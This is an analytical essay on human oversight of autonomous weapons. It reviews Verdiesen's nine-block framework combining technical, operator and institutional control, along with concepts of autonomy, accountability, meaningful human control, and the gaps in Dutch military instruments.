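# Human oversight of autonomous weapons: combining technical, operator and institutional control

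## What are autonomous weapons, control and accountability?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors and its stored description of a target determine what it strikes. The person who launched it may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news channel A News explained in its coverage of the United Nations talks on these weapons. Governments have held such talks for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years, but they have not agreed whether any new rules should be legally binding.

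Engineers can build limits into an autonomous weapon, commanders and operators can set the terms of its use, and ministries, parliaments and courts can authorise that use or examine it afterwards. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral dissertation written with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army, combined these kinds of human control in a framework of nine blocks, which Verdiesen had developed with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum. The argument depends on the meanings of autonomy, control and accountability. Each word has an everyday meaning and several technical ones, and much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons comes from people using the same word for different things.

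### Which weapons count

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Verdiesen follows two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law. They define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it, and whose attack nobody can stop once it has begun. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) starts from the 2012 US Department of Defense directive, whose definition is otherwise similar but omits the last condition, so it can include "human-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override.

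A ship's gun that finds and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by with a cut-off switch is autonomous under the American definition but not the Dutch one. The wider American definition is more useful for a study of oversight, because the cut-off switch is one of the controls whose value is disputed. Boutin also includes "semi-autonomous" weapons in the category, but they fit badly because they engage only targets an operator has selected.

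A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because its pilot, who may be on another continent, flies the aircraft, picks the target and fires. Verdiesen reports a four-step scale of autonomy by the ethicist Jai Galliott. The lowest step is the teleoperated machine, whose operator controls every powered movement. With "supervisory autonomy", the operator specifies positions or basic actions and must watch the machine closely. With "task autonomy", the operator names a general task and the machine works out how to do it and carries it out. The operator can usually oversee the machine, but it can function without oversight. The highest step is a system that would create its own tasks, with no human input beyond the decision to build it. Verdiesen thinks this step is unrealistic, and objects in particular to Galliott's suggestion that such machines might imitate human moral capacities.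 An autonomous weapon in the sense used here has task autonomy.

The scale applies more to a machine's functions than to the machine as a whole. NATO authors cited by Verdiesen advise against defining "autonomous systems" at all, because machines are autonomous only in certain functions, such as navigation. A drone that flies itself to a patrol area and then waits for a human to choose the target and fire is autonomous in its navigation, but it is not an autonomous weapon.

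Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either, because it does not carry out attacks. Boutin lists such decision-support systems among the military uses of artificial intelligence that people tend to overlook when they focus on autonomous weapons. Her analysis shows that the difference can be small in practice. When an algorithm picks a target from millions of data points, the soldier who must accept or refuse it has little information that a person could absorb, and little time to absorb it. Operators also tend towards automation bias, accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. Formally, a human still chooses to attack, but this does not guarantee the quality of the choice.

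A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. Verdiesen's dissertation initially describes autonomous weapons as weapons equipped with artificial intelligence, whereas A News notes that not all of them rely on it. The broader definition is better, and it is supported by a criterion that Verdiesen reports from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. They call a system autonomous if it can change its internal states without another agent's direct intervention, and they include both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn. On their account, a car-factory robot that repeats a predetermined task is automated rather than autonomous.

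### Autonomous about what, and from whom?

Calling a machine autonomous omits most of the information unless we also say in what matter and with respect to whom. In *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003) express this as "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the agent, μ is the goal or matter in question, and y is another party from whom the agent is independent in that matter. Verdiesen illustrates this with a drone. The operator (y) enters the coordinates of a destination, and the drone (x) works out its own route (μ). The drone is therefore autonomous about the route with respect to its operator, but not about the destination.

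Changing any of the three terms can change the answer. The same drone might be independent of its operator but depend entirely on a satellite signal to navigate. Castelfranchi (2011) makes the general point that whether an agent is autonomous can depend on the other party, the context and the goal. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) adds the resources an agent needs. An agent that relies on others for a resource is not autonomous with respect to that resource.

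Verdiesen takes three kinds of autonomy from the 2003 formula. An agent with executive autonomy can choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. One with goal autonomy can set its own goals, and one with social autonomy can carry out its goals without other agents. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) had already distinguished means from goals by separating executive from "motivational" autonomy, and in 2011 Castelfranchi described having one's own goals as the true form of autonomy.

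By this standard, even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, because people set its goal and decide to deploy it. It also operates within boundary conditions, such as a limited area of operations. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in a certain valley for two hours, people have already chosen the war, the valley and the class of target, and the weapon selects which vehicle to attack, when, and from what angle.

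Verdiesen's argument is sound, but it is less reassuring than it may appear. The formula treats the choice of a particular vehicle as a choice of means, although that choice is what matters to the people inside. Executive autonomy also varies widely in degree. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, tie an agent's level of autonomy to the level of delegation, and an order to attack radar stations on an empty coast delegates far less than an order to attack armed men in a town. Yet both weapons would have only executive autonomy. The concept does establish that a person set the goal of every attack and can therefore be asked about it.

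Verdiesen distinguishes autonomy in weapons from autonomy as a human value, which in medical ethics means acting intentionally and free of controlling influences. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, examines how the idea of personal autonomy changes when people apply the term to machines, especially in defence.

### Accountability and blame

In ordinary speech, people often call officials or organisations "accountable" simply to praise them. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this use of accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which someone can hold an actor to account. The second sense is the relevant one for weapons, because one can check whether such a mechanism exists.

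Verdiesen adopts a definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an earlier article about the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual official or an organisation. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a minister, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

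Scholars have disputed whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition, since some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens keeps it because, he argues, an actor who cannot face consequences is only handing over information. The consequences need only be possible. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. Another body may also do the enforcing, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then presses the minister. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A defence ministry that published figures on its air strikes online would be more transparent, but it would have given account in his sense only if a particular forum examined the figures and could demand an explanation.

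Bovens sorts accountability by forum and finds at least five types:

- **Political:** civil servants answer to their minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters.
- **Legal:** officials answer to courts. Bovens calls this the most unambiguous type, because judges apply detailed legal standards.
- **Administrative:** agencies answer to auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen, who stand outside them.
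- **Professional:** doctors, engineers or police officers answer to their peers, through codes of practice and disciplinary bodies.
- **Social:** agencies answer to interest groups, charities and the public. Bovens doubts that this is always full accountability, since such groups often cannot judge or sanction and it may be unclear who exactly the forum is.

After a single strike, a minister could have to answer to parliament, an officer to a court and a ministry to its auditors, and each forum would apply different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The engineers who designed the weapon may not have to answer to most of these forums. Verdiesen cites Udo Pesch, who argues that engineers work between the market, the state and science, have no clearly defined forum, and rely on codes of conduct with too little institutional force.

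The forum also faces the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or call the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates. It can also treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual on their own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, although most public organisations officially work from the top down. An autonomous weapon adds the contributions of programmers, testers and buyers to those of an already long chain of command.

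Accountability is also distinct from blame. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose scheme Verdiesen uses, begins with the direction in which responsibility looks. Looking forward, A is responsible to B for X if A owes it to B to see to it that X happens. Looking backward, A is responsible to B for X if it is fitting for B to hold A responsible. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability all look backward, but they do not ask for the same things. For blameworthiness Van de Poel sets three conditions:

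1. Capacity: the agent is able to act responsibly, that is, has moral agency.
2. Causality: an act or omission of the agent is connected to the outcome.
3. Wrongdoing: there is reasonable suspicion that the agent did something wrong or could have prevented a wrong.

Accountability requires only that the agent explain what happened. For example, a commander might launch a weapon after every proper check, but a hidden sensor fault sends it into a farmer's tractor. She has moral agency and is causally connected to the strike, so an inquiry may rightly demand a complete explanation from her. If the explanation shows that she did nothing wrong, she is still accountable but not to blame. Liability, the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for damage, often rests on moral fault but follows the rules of the relevant legal system.

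The third condition connects the two ideas. Once there is good reason for suspicion, Van de Poel puts the burden on the agent to clear herself, which she does by giving an account. A commander who cannot find out what her weapon did will struggle to give one.

Verdiesen uses the distinction to criticise much of the existing literature. She argues that writers who warn of an "accountability gap" in autonomous weapons are often describing a situation in which nobody is to blame. She uses the term for a situation in which nobody can give, or be made to give, an adequate account. The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. A good recording device, for example, may make it possible to explain what happened, but there may still be nobody to blame.

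### Control and oversight

"Control" has at least three senses in this debate. To an engineer, it is a feedback loop. A thermostat measures room temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. A nuclear power plant does the same on a larger scale, with sensors, a memory of past responses and a need for stability. A weapon's feedback loop can work perfectly while the weapon follows the wrong vehicle. Verdiesen finds the engineering sense too mechanical for cases in which a human must answer for what an intelligent system does.

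In the social sciences, control usually means power over another agent's behaviour. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell says that X controls Y if X can induce Y's behaviour, through means that include laws, sanctions and political instructions. Verdiesen calls this the socio-technical sense because agents often use technology to influence one another. She concedes that it was framed for people and does not explicitly cover power over intelligent machines.

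The third sense is institutional supervision, in which organisations or forums monitor and govern what agents do. In practice, these institutions may be weak or missing, as Pesch found for engineers. Verdiesen traces the demand for "meaningful human control" to the shortcomings of these older notions. This disputed requirement is that people keep enough control over a weapon to remain responsible for its effects.

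Oversight means the supervision and review of those who exercise control, including by institutions outside the operation. The philosopher Robert Goodin, quoted by Verdiesen, writes that a supervising agent must satisfy itself that some process will bring about the desired result, check from time to time that the process still works, and step in if it does not. Overseers have different degrees of power. Erika de Wet, writing on international institutions, distinguishes vertical oversight, in which a parent body can impose sanctions on a subordinate one, from horizontal oversight, which is often voluntary and relies mostly on social pressure or public shaming. She also describes an intermediate form, in which the supervising body has a formal mandate but no hierarchical authority and often reports to a higher body.

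Control can also come at different times. Madalina Busuioc divides a principal's control over an agent into three phases. *Ex ante* control sets the limits of the agent's freedom before the task begins. *Ongoing* control is informal and direct, and specifies the goals but not the actions. *Ex post* control comes after the principal has delegated the task and given up direct control. The agent provides information, the two discuss it, and the principal evaluates whether the agent kept to its mandate. For the weapon in the valley, the commander's limits on area and time are ex ante control, an instruction during the flight to switch to another class of target would be ongoing control, and the inquiry afterwards is ex post control.

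A weapon with executive autonomy can still be under ongoing control, although Verdiesen concludes that it cannot. Ongoing control, as Busuioc describes it, leaves the choice of actions to the agent, and so does executive autonomy. A drone that picks its own route, for example, remains under ongoing control if its operator can send it a new destination. The separate condition in the Dutch definition that nobody can stop the attack does rule out ongoing control, but only some weapons meet it, depending on how they work and how their users employ them.

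Busuioc treats ex post control and accountability as the same thing, and Bovens also regards accountability as retrospective. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum may monitor an actor while the actor is still acting, but treats accountability itself as basically retrospective. Expecting to be held to account can still affect earlier decisions. Bovens observes that officials who expect a hostile forum adjust their policies in advance. Similarly, an officer who knows that an inquiry will follow may plan a strike more carefully.

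Some scholars treat control and accountability as one relationship. For Koppell, if X controls Y, then Y is accountable to X, and Arthur Lupia calls an agent accountable when the principal can exercise control over it. Bovens argues that accountability is a form of control, but that many forms of control are not accountability. Orders, directives, financial incentives and laws can all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain that conduct to a forum. When a commander orders a crew to keep a weapon north of a river, the order controls the crew and, through them, the weapon, but the crew has not yet had to explain anything. Accountability begins when the crew must answer to a body that can question their account of where the weapon went and impose consequences.

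## How does the framework combine three layers of control?

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy towards autonomous weapons. By May 2014 it was a major theme of the United Nations talks, although the people using it had not agreed on what it meant. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum thought most definitions were too narrow because they dealt only with the relation between one operator and one weapon. Their framework adds the institutions that authorise a weapon's use and question its users afterwards.

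### Meaningful human control

An influential early definition came from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared what advocates of the phrase were asking for with the way armed forces already use weapons. They arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
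2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training are good enough to give people effective control over the weapon.

The standard is less strict than it may sound. Horowitz and Scharre argue that any usable definition of meaningful human control must cover cases such as a fighter pilot who may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the aircraft comes from sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile after it is fired. Horowitz and Scharre also report a disagreement about the phrase's legal status. Some people treat it as a design principle that helps armed forces obey the existing laws of war. Others want a separate rule, under which a weapon could comply with all existing law and still be illegal for lack of human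 control.

Verdiesen objects that the three components apply to weapons in general, and that the approach focuses on one controller and one machine. The first point is true, but it is hardly a defect in a definition deliberately based on existing weapons. The second is overstated, because the third component already involves designers, testers and trainers. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, Article 36's original report also required adequate information for "others responsible for attack planning" as well as the operator. Neither account specifies a body to which all these people must answer.

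*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a more philosophical account, from Delft, that starts from the debate about free will. It draws on "compatibilist" theories, which hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Present-day versions emphasize a person's capacity for rational control. This matters for weapons because, for a compatibilist, handing a decision to a machine need not end human responsibility for it. The task is then to work out what kind of control preserves that responsibility.

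Having a person "in the loop" is not enough to ensure human control. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on contributes to the attack, but may have no information about the target and no real alternative. Another operator may have real causal power but misjudge what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two necessary conditions for control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. Verdiesen's fuller statement of tracing also requires that person to have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system.

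Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles, and one crew climbs out to surrender. The commander has a strong moral reason to hold fire. A weapon that cannot detect the surrender, or cannot change its behaviour in response, fails the tracking condition in that setting. If nobody who designed or launched the weapon understood this limitation, it also fails the tracing condition. Neither condition requires a person to hold a cut-off switch, so a weapon that nobody can recall might satisfy both in a simple enough environment.

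*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, turns tracking into more specific design requirements, using the case of cars that can switch between human and automated driving. Verdiesen reports that they also argue that several agents can control a system at once, including a company, a society or a state. They place kinds of human reasons on a scale according to their distance from the system's behaviour. A driver's wish to turn left is close to what the car does, while a government's road safety policy is further away.

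Verdiesen calls this the broad notion of meaningful human control and still finds it insufficient, because it leaves out the design of institutions. She argues that accountability needs strong mechanisms for overseeing, discussing and verifying what a system does. She adds that the literature offers no consistent, usable concept. In her view, "control" ordinarily means the power to cause or prevent an outcome, and people lose that power once they launch an autonomous weapon. At the start of her doctoral research, she had already argued in *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2019) that the autonomy and adaptability of artificial intelligence rule out control in the strict sense.

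The argument about lost control does not refute the Delft account, because tracking and tracing were meant to describe a kind of control that can exist without direct intervention. Verdiesen acknowledges this elsewhere in the dissertation. The argument also depends on the narrow Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes weapons that an operator can stop. Verdiesen's point about institutions is much stronger, and the framework depends on it.

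### Three layers, three phases, nine blocks

The framework's layers come from Van den Berg's model of cyberspace. The technology is at the centre. The socio-technical layer around it covers how people use the technology in their activities, and the outer governance layer covers how institutions govern those activities. Verdiesen matches these layers to the engineering, socio-technical and institutional senses of control.

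She then divides each of the three layers into phases before, during and after a weapon's deployment, following Busuioc's division into ex ante, ongoing and ex post control. This produces nine blocks, which she numbers from the top left.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | **1. Ex ante supervision.** Institutions set up forums and define who must account to whom. | **2.** Empty: the literature review found no process of oversight here. | **3. Ex post review.** Forums can demand an account and impose sanctions if it is unsatisfactory. |
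| Socio-technical | **4. Ex ante control.** Operators set the right limits and correctly appreciate what the weapon can and cannot do. | **5. Ongoing control.** Operators understand what the weapon is doing and can interact with it meaningfully. | **6. Ex post control.** Operators can inspect and assess the weapon's behaviour and account for it. |
| Technical | **7. Input.** The weapon can receive the right input from its operators. | **8. Feedback mechanism.** The weapon reliably and verifiably checks its output against its goals. | **9. Output.** People can verify and understand the output and the processes behind it. |

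Each layer has a different kind of requirement. The technical requirements are properties of a machine, which engineers can test. Verdiesen describes the socio-technical requirements as psychological and motivational, since operators must be able to understand the weapon and willing to make the effort. The governance layer consists of political arrangements. An assessor would therefore need different evidence for each layer, such as test results for block 8, studies of trained crews for block 5 and legal powers for block 3.

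The dissertation's description of block 8 refers to checks "during development", although the block belongs to the deployment phase. The diagram and the later discussion make sense only if the feedback mechanism operates while the weapon is in use.

### Following a flight boundary through the blocks

Verdiesen illustrates input and output with a geographical limit, which also shows how the blocks depend on one another. An armed drone, for example, might have to stay north of a river. In block 1, a ministry authorises the operation and decides which body will examine it afterwards. In block 4, the commander chooses the river as the limit because there is a town on the southern bank. In block 7, an operator enters the line as coordinates.

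In flight, the drone repeatedly compares its position with the line and turns back when it comes too close (block 8). It stores its track so that a technician can check whether the drone stayed inside after it lands (block 9). If it crossed the river, the operator and the commander use the record to explain why (block 6). An inquiry hears the explanation, compares it with the orders and decides whether anyone should face consequences (block 3).

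Authority runs down the first column, data along the bottom row, and explanations up the last column. Verdiesen observes that without suitable input there is no feedback and no output to examine, and without the output nobody can account for the weapon's behaviour. She also thinks that block 1 affects all the others. For instance, if the ministry never specifies who must report on boundary violations, the engineers may have no reason to store the drone's track.

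The drone can also fail when every technical check succeeds. Suppose the operator mistypes one coordinate and places the line two kilometres too far south. The drone compares its position with the wrong line, so it flies over the town and records no violation. Someone who examined only blocks 7 to 9 would not find the error. An inquiry can find it only by comparing the flight record with the commander's original order, so the forum needs documents from the first column as well as data from the last.

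Verdiesen works through a similar problem in what she calls a toy example. An autonomous drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It detects three people behind a rock, identifies them by facial recognition as members of an opponent group who are aiming weapons at the soldiers, and attacks. The required confidence was 99 per cent. The review afterwards shows that the software had identified two of the people with 100 per cent confidence but the third with only 97. An outside audit then shows that the software had applied the threshold to the group's average, which was exactly 99.

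The input was at fault because the requirement did not make clear that each individual had to reach the threshold. In the example, the discovery leads to a technical change, and a weapon review committee assesses the modified weapon before anyone uses it again. This would protect people in later operations, but the discovery comes after the third person has been attacked. The discovery also depends on a design choice in block 9 about what the drone stores. If the drone had stored only the group average, or only the fact that it had passed the test, the reviewers would have seen only that the weapon met its criterion.

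### Three accountability gaps

Each layer can fail in a way that leaves nobody able, or obliged, to give an adequate account. Verdiesen accordingly defines three accountability gaps.

A *technical accountability gap* exists when people cannot retrieve information about the machine's decisions. The drone may have recorded its position but not why it chose a particular vehicle, or the manufacturer may have locked the data. The operator can then report that the drone fired, but no one in the armed forces can explain why it chose that target.

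In a *socio-technical accountability gap*, the information exists but the operators cannot interpret it. An expert could read the confidence scores in the drone's log and see that it had confused a tractor with an armoured vehicle, but the crew has never learned what the scores mean. Verdiesen adds that operators who do not expect to have to explain anything may also lack the motivation to learn. She links their lack of skill to Van de Poel's capacity condition for blame, but the two are only loosely related, because that condition concerns moral agency and a crew that cannot read a log is still capable of acting responsibly. The crew may even be to blame for using a weapon it did not understand.

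A *governance accountability gap* exists when no institution presses people to account for their actions, even if they could. The crew has the log and understands it, but no court, inspector or parliamentary committee asks to see it. Commanders and engineers can also escape questioning this way. Verdiesen points out that junior staff lose protection too when the institutional setting is missing. Without a proper inquiry into who ordered, bought and approved the weapon, the operator who launched it may be blamed for decisions made at much higher levels.

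Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. An army could install excellent recorders in its drones and train its crews to read them, yet no outside body might have the right to see the results. A parliament with full legal powers could hold a hearing and learn nothing because the weapon had kept no usable record.

### The empty block

Block 2 is empty in the version of the framework that Verdiesen derived from the academic literature. Her review found institutional supervision before deployment and institutional review afterwards, but no process for institutions to oversee a weapon while it is in use.

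She expects the absence to weaken other blocks. If no institution is watching during deployment, nobody supervises the ongoing control that the operators are supposed to exercise in block 5. When those operators later give their account in block 6, no independent body can confirm it, and the review in block 3 has to proceed without that confirmation. If a crew reported that its drone had turned back at the river, for example, the inquiry would rely on the crew and its equipment.

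The argument establishes a need for independent evidence, but not that an institution must be present during the operation to collect it. A sealed recorder that the crew could not alter would let an inquiry verify the drone's track a month later, and satellite images might do the same. The better reason for having an overseer in block 2 is that it could intervene before the harm was done, which no later review can do.

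A country can also have an empty block 2 without a governance accountability gap, although Verdiesen connects the two. She defines the gap as the lack of an institution that makes people account for their actions. A country with no live monitoring could still have a powerful military court that does this, though monitoring might make the court's work easier.

Verdiesen writes only that her literature study found no such process. Goodin's account of supervision, which she quotes, includes checks while a process is running, but she could not find an institution that carries out such checks on weapons. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022), she proposes to fill the block by monitoring the weapon's observable behaviour, while treating block 5 as a black box.

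### Does meaningful human control already include institutions?

Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that they never made the mistake the framework corrects. Tracing covers the whole chain of design and operation, so it includes the engineers as well as the operator. Tracking concerns the moral reasons of designers and of those who deploy the weapon, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extend it to companies and states. Santoni de Sio also co-wrote both of these accounts and the framework that is supposed to go beyond them.

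Later accounts strengthen the reply. Verdiesen describes Steven Umbrello's account, which locates control in a network of decisions that includes operational planning and identifying targets. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require the relevant people to have both the ability and the authority to control the system, and authority normally comes from an institution. Verdiesen nevertheless places both accounts in the socio-technical layer, along with a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini to vary human control according to the weapon and how it is used. She argues that all three concentrate on the interaction between humans and machines and disregard the governance layer.

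That description is too sweeping for Umbrello's account, since military planning is an institutional activity. But Verdiesen is right that these approaches lack a forum in Bovens's sense. A state's reasons can shape a weapon's behaviour, and an investigator can trace a strike to an engineer who understood the weapon perfectly, even if no court or parliament has the power to question that engineer. Tracing can identify someone who could answer for the strike, while Blocks 1 and 3 add the obligation to answer and the prospect of consequences.

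The framework relies on the account of meaningful human control that it is meant to extend. Block 8 requires the system to keep responding to the operators' reasons (their goals and norms), which is very close to tracking. Blocks 4 to 6 require people who understand the weapon, which is much of what tracing demands. Verdiesen presents oversight in some passages as a complement to meaningful human control and in others as an alternative to it, but only the first description fits her framework.

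The framework makes some disputed questions easier to handle. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, notes that critics often call meaningful human control vague and impractical, and that it is still unclear who exercises it, when and within what limits. The nine blocks organise possible answers to "who" and "when", but provide no way to measure how much control is enough in any block.

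### Does combining the layers work?

Verdiesen's main claim is that combining control mechanisms in the three layers will lead to comprehensive human oversight, and that this oversight "may ensure solid controllability and accountability". The first part is true by definition, because comprehensive human oversight means the combination of those mechanisms. The second part is a claim about the world, but its strength is unclear because "ensure" means to guarantee, while "may" makes the guarantee only a possibility.

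Accountability does not require all nine blocks to be filled. After a gun crew fires an ordinary artillery shell, nobody can supervise or redirect it, and the shell has no feedback mechanism. Blocks 5 and 8 are therefore empty while the shell is in flight, and block 2 may be empty too, but a military court can still question the officer who ordered the shot. Even block 1 is not strictly necessary, because states have sometimes set up war crimes tribunals after the events in question.

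The case for blocks 3 and 6 is much stronger, because they supply the forum and the explanation that accountability in Bovens's sense requires. In practice, accountability also needs some reliable evidence, usually from block 9. Controllability has different requirements. If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, people can control it only through the limits they set beforehand, so control depends entirely on blocks 4 and 7. Blocks 5 and 8 become important when the weapon can still receive instructions or correct its own course.

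Whether the nine blocks together are sufficient for control depends on how one reads them. Several of the requirements already include success, since operators must set the *right* limits, *correctly* appreciate the weapon's capabilities and understand what it is doing. People who met all of these every time would have a great deal of control, but they would learn little from the framework about how to achieve it. If one instead reads the blocks as a list of instruments, such as orders, recorders, reports and committees, they are not sufficient. An army can have a reporting procedure that officers complete carelessly, or a forum that never uses its power to impose sanctions.

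No empirical study has settled whether the framework works. Verdiesen improved it with comments from academic, military and industry experts, and published it in peer-reviewed work. She also conducted three expert interviews, in which a professor at her university assessed the framework's academic relevance, and a researcher at the Dutch aerospace centre and two air force drone operators explained how drone missions work in practice. She applied the framework to only one case, an airborne autonomous weapon in a small tactical operation, and warns that a scenario at a higher level of command might reveal different problems. She says the framework still lacks a structured and rigorous review, which she leaves to future work.

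The framework is therefore best used as a checklist for finding possible weaknesses. An empty block is a reason to ask whether something important is missing, but investigators would still have to show that the absence matters for the weapon in question. To begin validating the framework, researchers could fill in the blocks for weapons that struck the wrong target in past incidents and for comparable weapons that did not, then check whether the failures cluster where the framework predicts.

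They could also ask several analysts to assess the same weapon independently and compare the results. Verdiesen's use of block 2 suggests that the analysts might disagree. She finds the block empty in the academic literature, but fills it with the armed forces' own targeting process when she turns to military practice. For autonomous weapons, she finds it empty again because no *independent* institution monitors them. The targeting process was not independent either, so her answer changed partly because she added the requirement of independence.

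## Where do existing military instruments leave gaps?

Dutch forces control their weapons through mandates, orders, procedures and reports. Verdiesen assigned nine of these instruments to the blocks of her framework and asked what would change if the weapon were autonomous. She found two gaps. No independent institution monitors a weapon while it is in use (block 2), and no one controls the specific actions an autonomous weapon takes (block 5).

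Autonomy explains less of this than her analysis suggests. Much the same gaps appeared in a conventional Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015, where several other instruments failed even though they were formally in place.

### Nine instruments and what they control

In military usage, control means checking whether an operation is going to plan and correcting it if it is not. The word also covers "control measures", which limit where an operation takes place, how long it lasts and which forces take part. The Dutch instruments, numbered here by block, provide both kinds of control.

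1. The mission mandate comes from the United Nations or NATO before any troops leave. It is a political document about the mission's tasks and contains nothing specific about the use of weapons.
2. The targeting process is the planning cycle in which a military staff chooses what to attack and how.
3. The post-mission review is an evaluation that the government writes for parliament and publishes online. It covers the rules of engagement and the number of times the force used its weapons. The government sometimes orders another review five years later, but it does not do so as a matter of routine.
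4. The rules of engagement state when, where and how a force may use weapons. Commanders also settle who commands whom and which area each unit is responsible for.
5. A forward air controller directs attacking aircraft during the mission and can keep tighter or looser control over the release of a weapon.
6. A unit files an after-action report each time it uses a weapon. The report goes through the military police to the public prosecutors.
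7. The weapon control status sets how freely a unit may fire. In air defence, the settings run from firing only in self-defence or on a direct order to firing at anything the crew has not identified as friendly.
8. Missile guidance gives some weapons a feedback loop, so that a crew can control them during launch. Verdiesen counts most weapons as "fire-and-forget", with no such loop afterwards.
9. Battle damage assessment is the estimate, made after an attack, of its effect and of the collateral damage.

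The targeting process has six phases. In the first, the commander sets out the intent, objectives and guidance. In the second, the staff develops targets by finding and studying them, and in the third it analyses which available means would suit each one. The commander decides and assigns forces in the fourth phase. Crews plan and carry out the mission in the fifth, and analysts assess the result in the sixth, after which the cycle can start again.

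### How one instrument feeds the next

Before an attack, instructions become more specific as they pass down the framework. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the options for the weapon control status. Under a mandate to protect merchant ships, for example, the rules might allow a frigate to fire only at boats that attack a ship, and the frigate's captain would choose a restrictive status to match. The rules of engagement also guide the forward air controller and determine what the after-action report must account for.

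After the attack, information passes back up from the battle damage assessment to the after-action report. Verdiesen thinks that after-action reports should also inform the post-mission review. Commanders can then adjust the rules of engagement in response to these reports, and the procedures for forward air control can change with the rules.

At the top of the framework, this loop is often broken because the review's findings do not reach the next mandate. Verdiesen suggests this happens because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government conducts the review, and one country's view is hard to insert into a text that many countries have negotiated. She recommends trying to close the loop.

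The break exists, but the mandate is an odd place for most lessons about weapons because it does not mention them. If a review found that a weapon's sensors confused tractors with armoured vehicles, that finding would be more useful in the rules of engagement or in the next decision to buy or deploy the weapon. A government can also use lessons from an operation in its own decision to take part. The Dutch cabinet informs parliament in an Article 100 letter before it sends forces abroad, and it sent a new letter in 2016 during the air campaign that included Hawija. Verdiesen's map leaves out the national decision to take part, although that decision is the part of block 1 that the Netherlands controls.

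### The two gaps for autonomous weapons

Verdiesen concludes that existing instruments are sufficient to limit an autonomous weapon's area of operations, the duration of the operation and the deployment itself. People still set the weapon's criteria beforehand under the rules of engagement and the mandate, and can still assess the damage and file a report afterwards. The difficulties arise during deployment.

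The targeting process in block 2 does not count as independent oversight, because it belongs to the armed forces. Any reflection on principles and values during an operation takes place within the military. Soldiers who break military law must answer to a military court, but only afterwards.

In block 5, a forward air controller can refuse to let a pilot release a bomb. An autonomous weapon makes its choices after the last human decision of this kind. If a commander sends it to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, nobody directs it to one vehicle rather than another. Verdiesen infers this from the weapon's executive autonomy.

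Under the Dutch definition of fully autonomous weapons, nobody can stop the attack after launch, and this creates the block 5 gap. Any other army would have the same gap with these weapons, and training more forward air controllers would not close it.

For weapons that an operator can still stop or redirect, Verdiesen calls it an open question how far, and under what conditions, operators could effectively supervise a partly autonomous weapon, given its speed and complexity. She adds that the answer may depend on whether the instruments used before and after the attack give operators the skills and motivation they need. This is an empirical question about what trained crews manage to do in practice, so it cannot be answered from the map.

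A government that decided against autonomous weapons would still have the block 2 gap, because the targeting process is no more independent when a pilot drops an ordinary bomb. Autonomy may make the gap more serious, since the pilot of a crewed aircraft can at least describe the strike afterwards.

### Problems with the map

The columns of the map cover different periods depending on the row. In the top row, they cover a whole mission, which can last for years. The mandate comes before the troops leave, and the review comes after the mission ends. In the lower rows, the columns cover a single attack, and a unit may file hundreds of after-action reports before anyone writes the mission review. "During deployment" therefore means during the mission in block 2 but during the attack in blocks 5 and 8.

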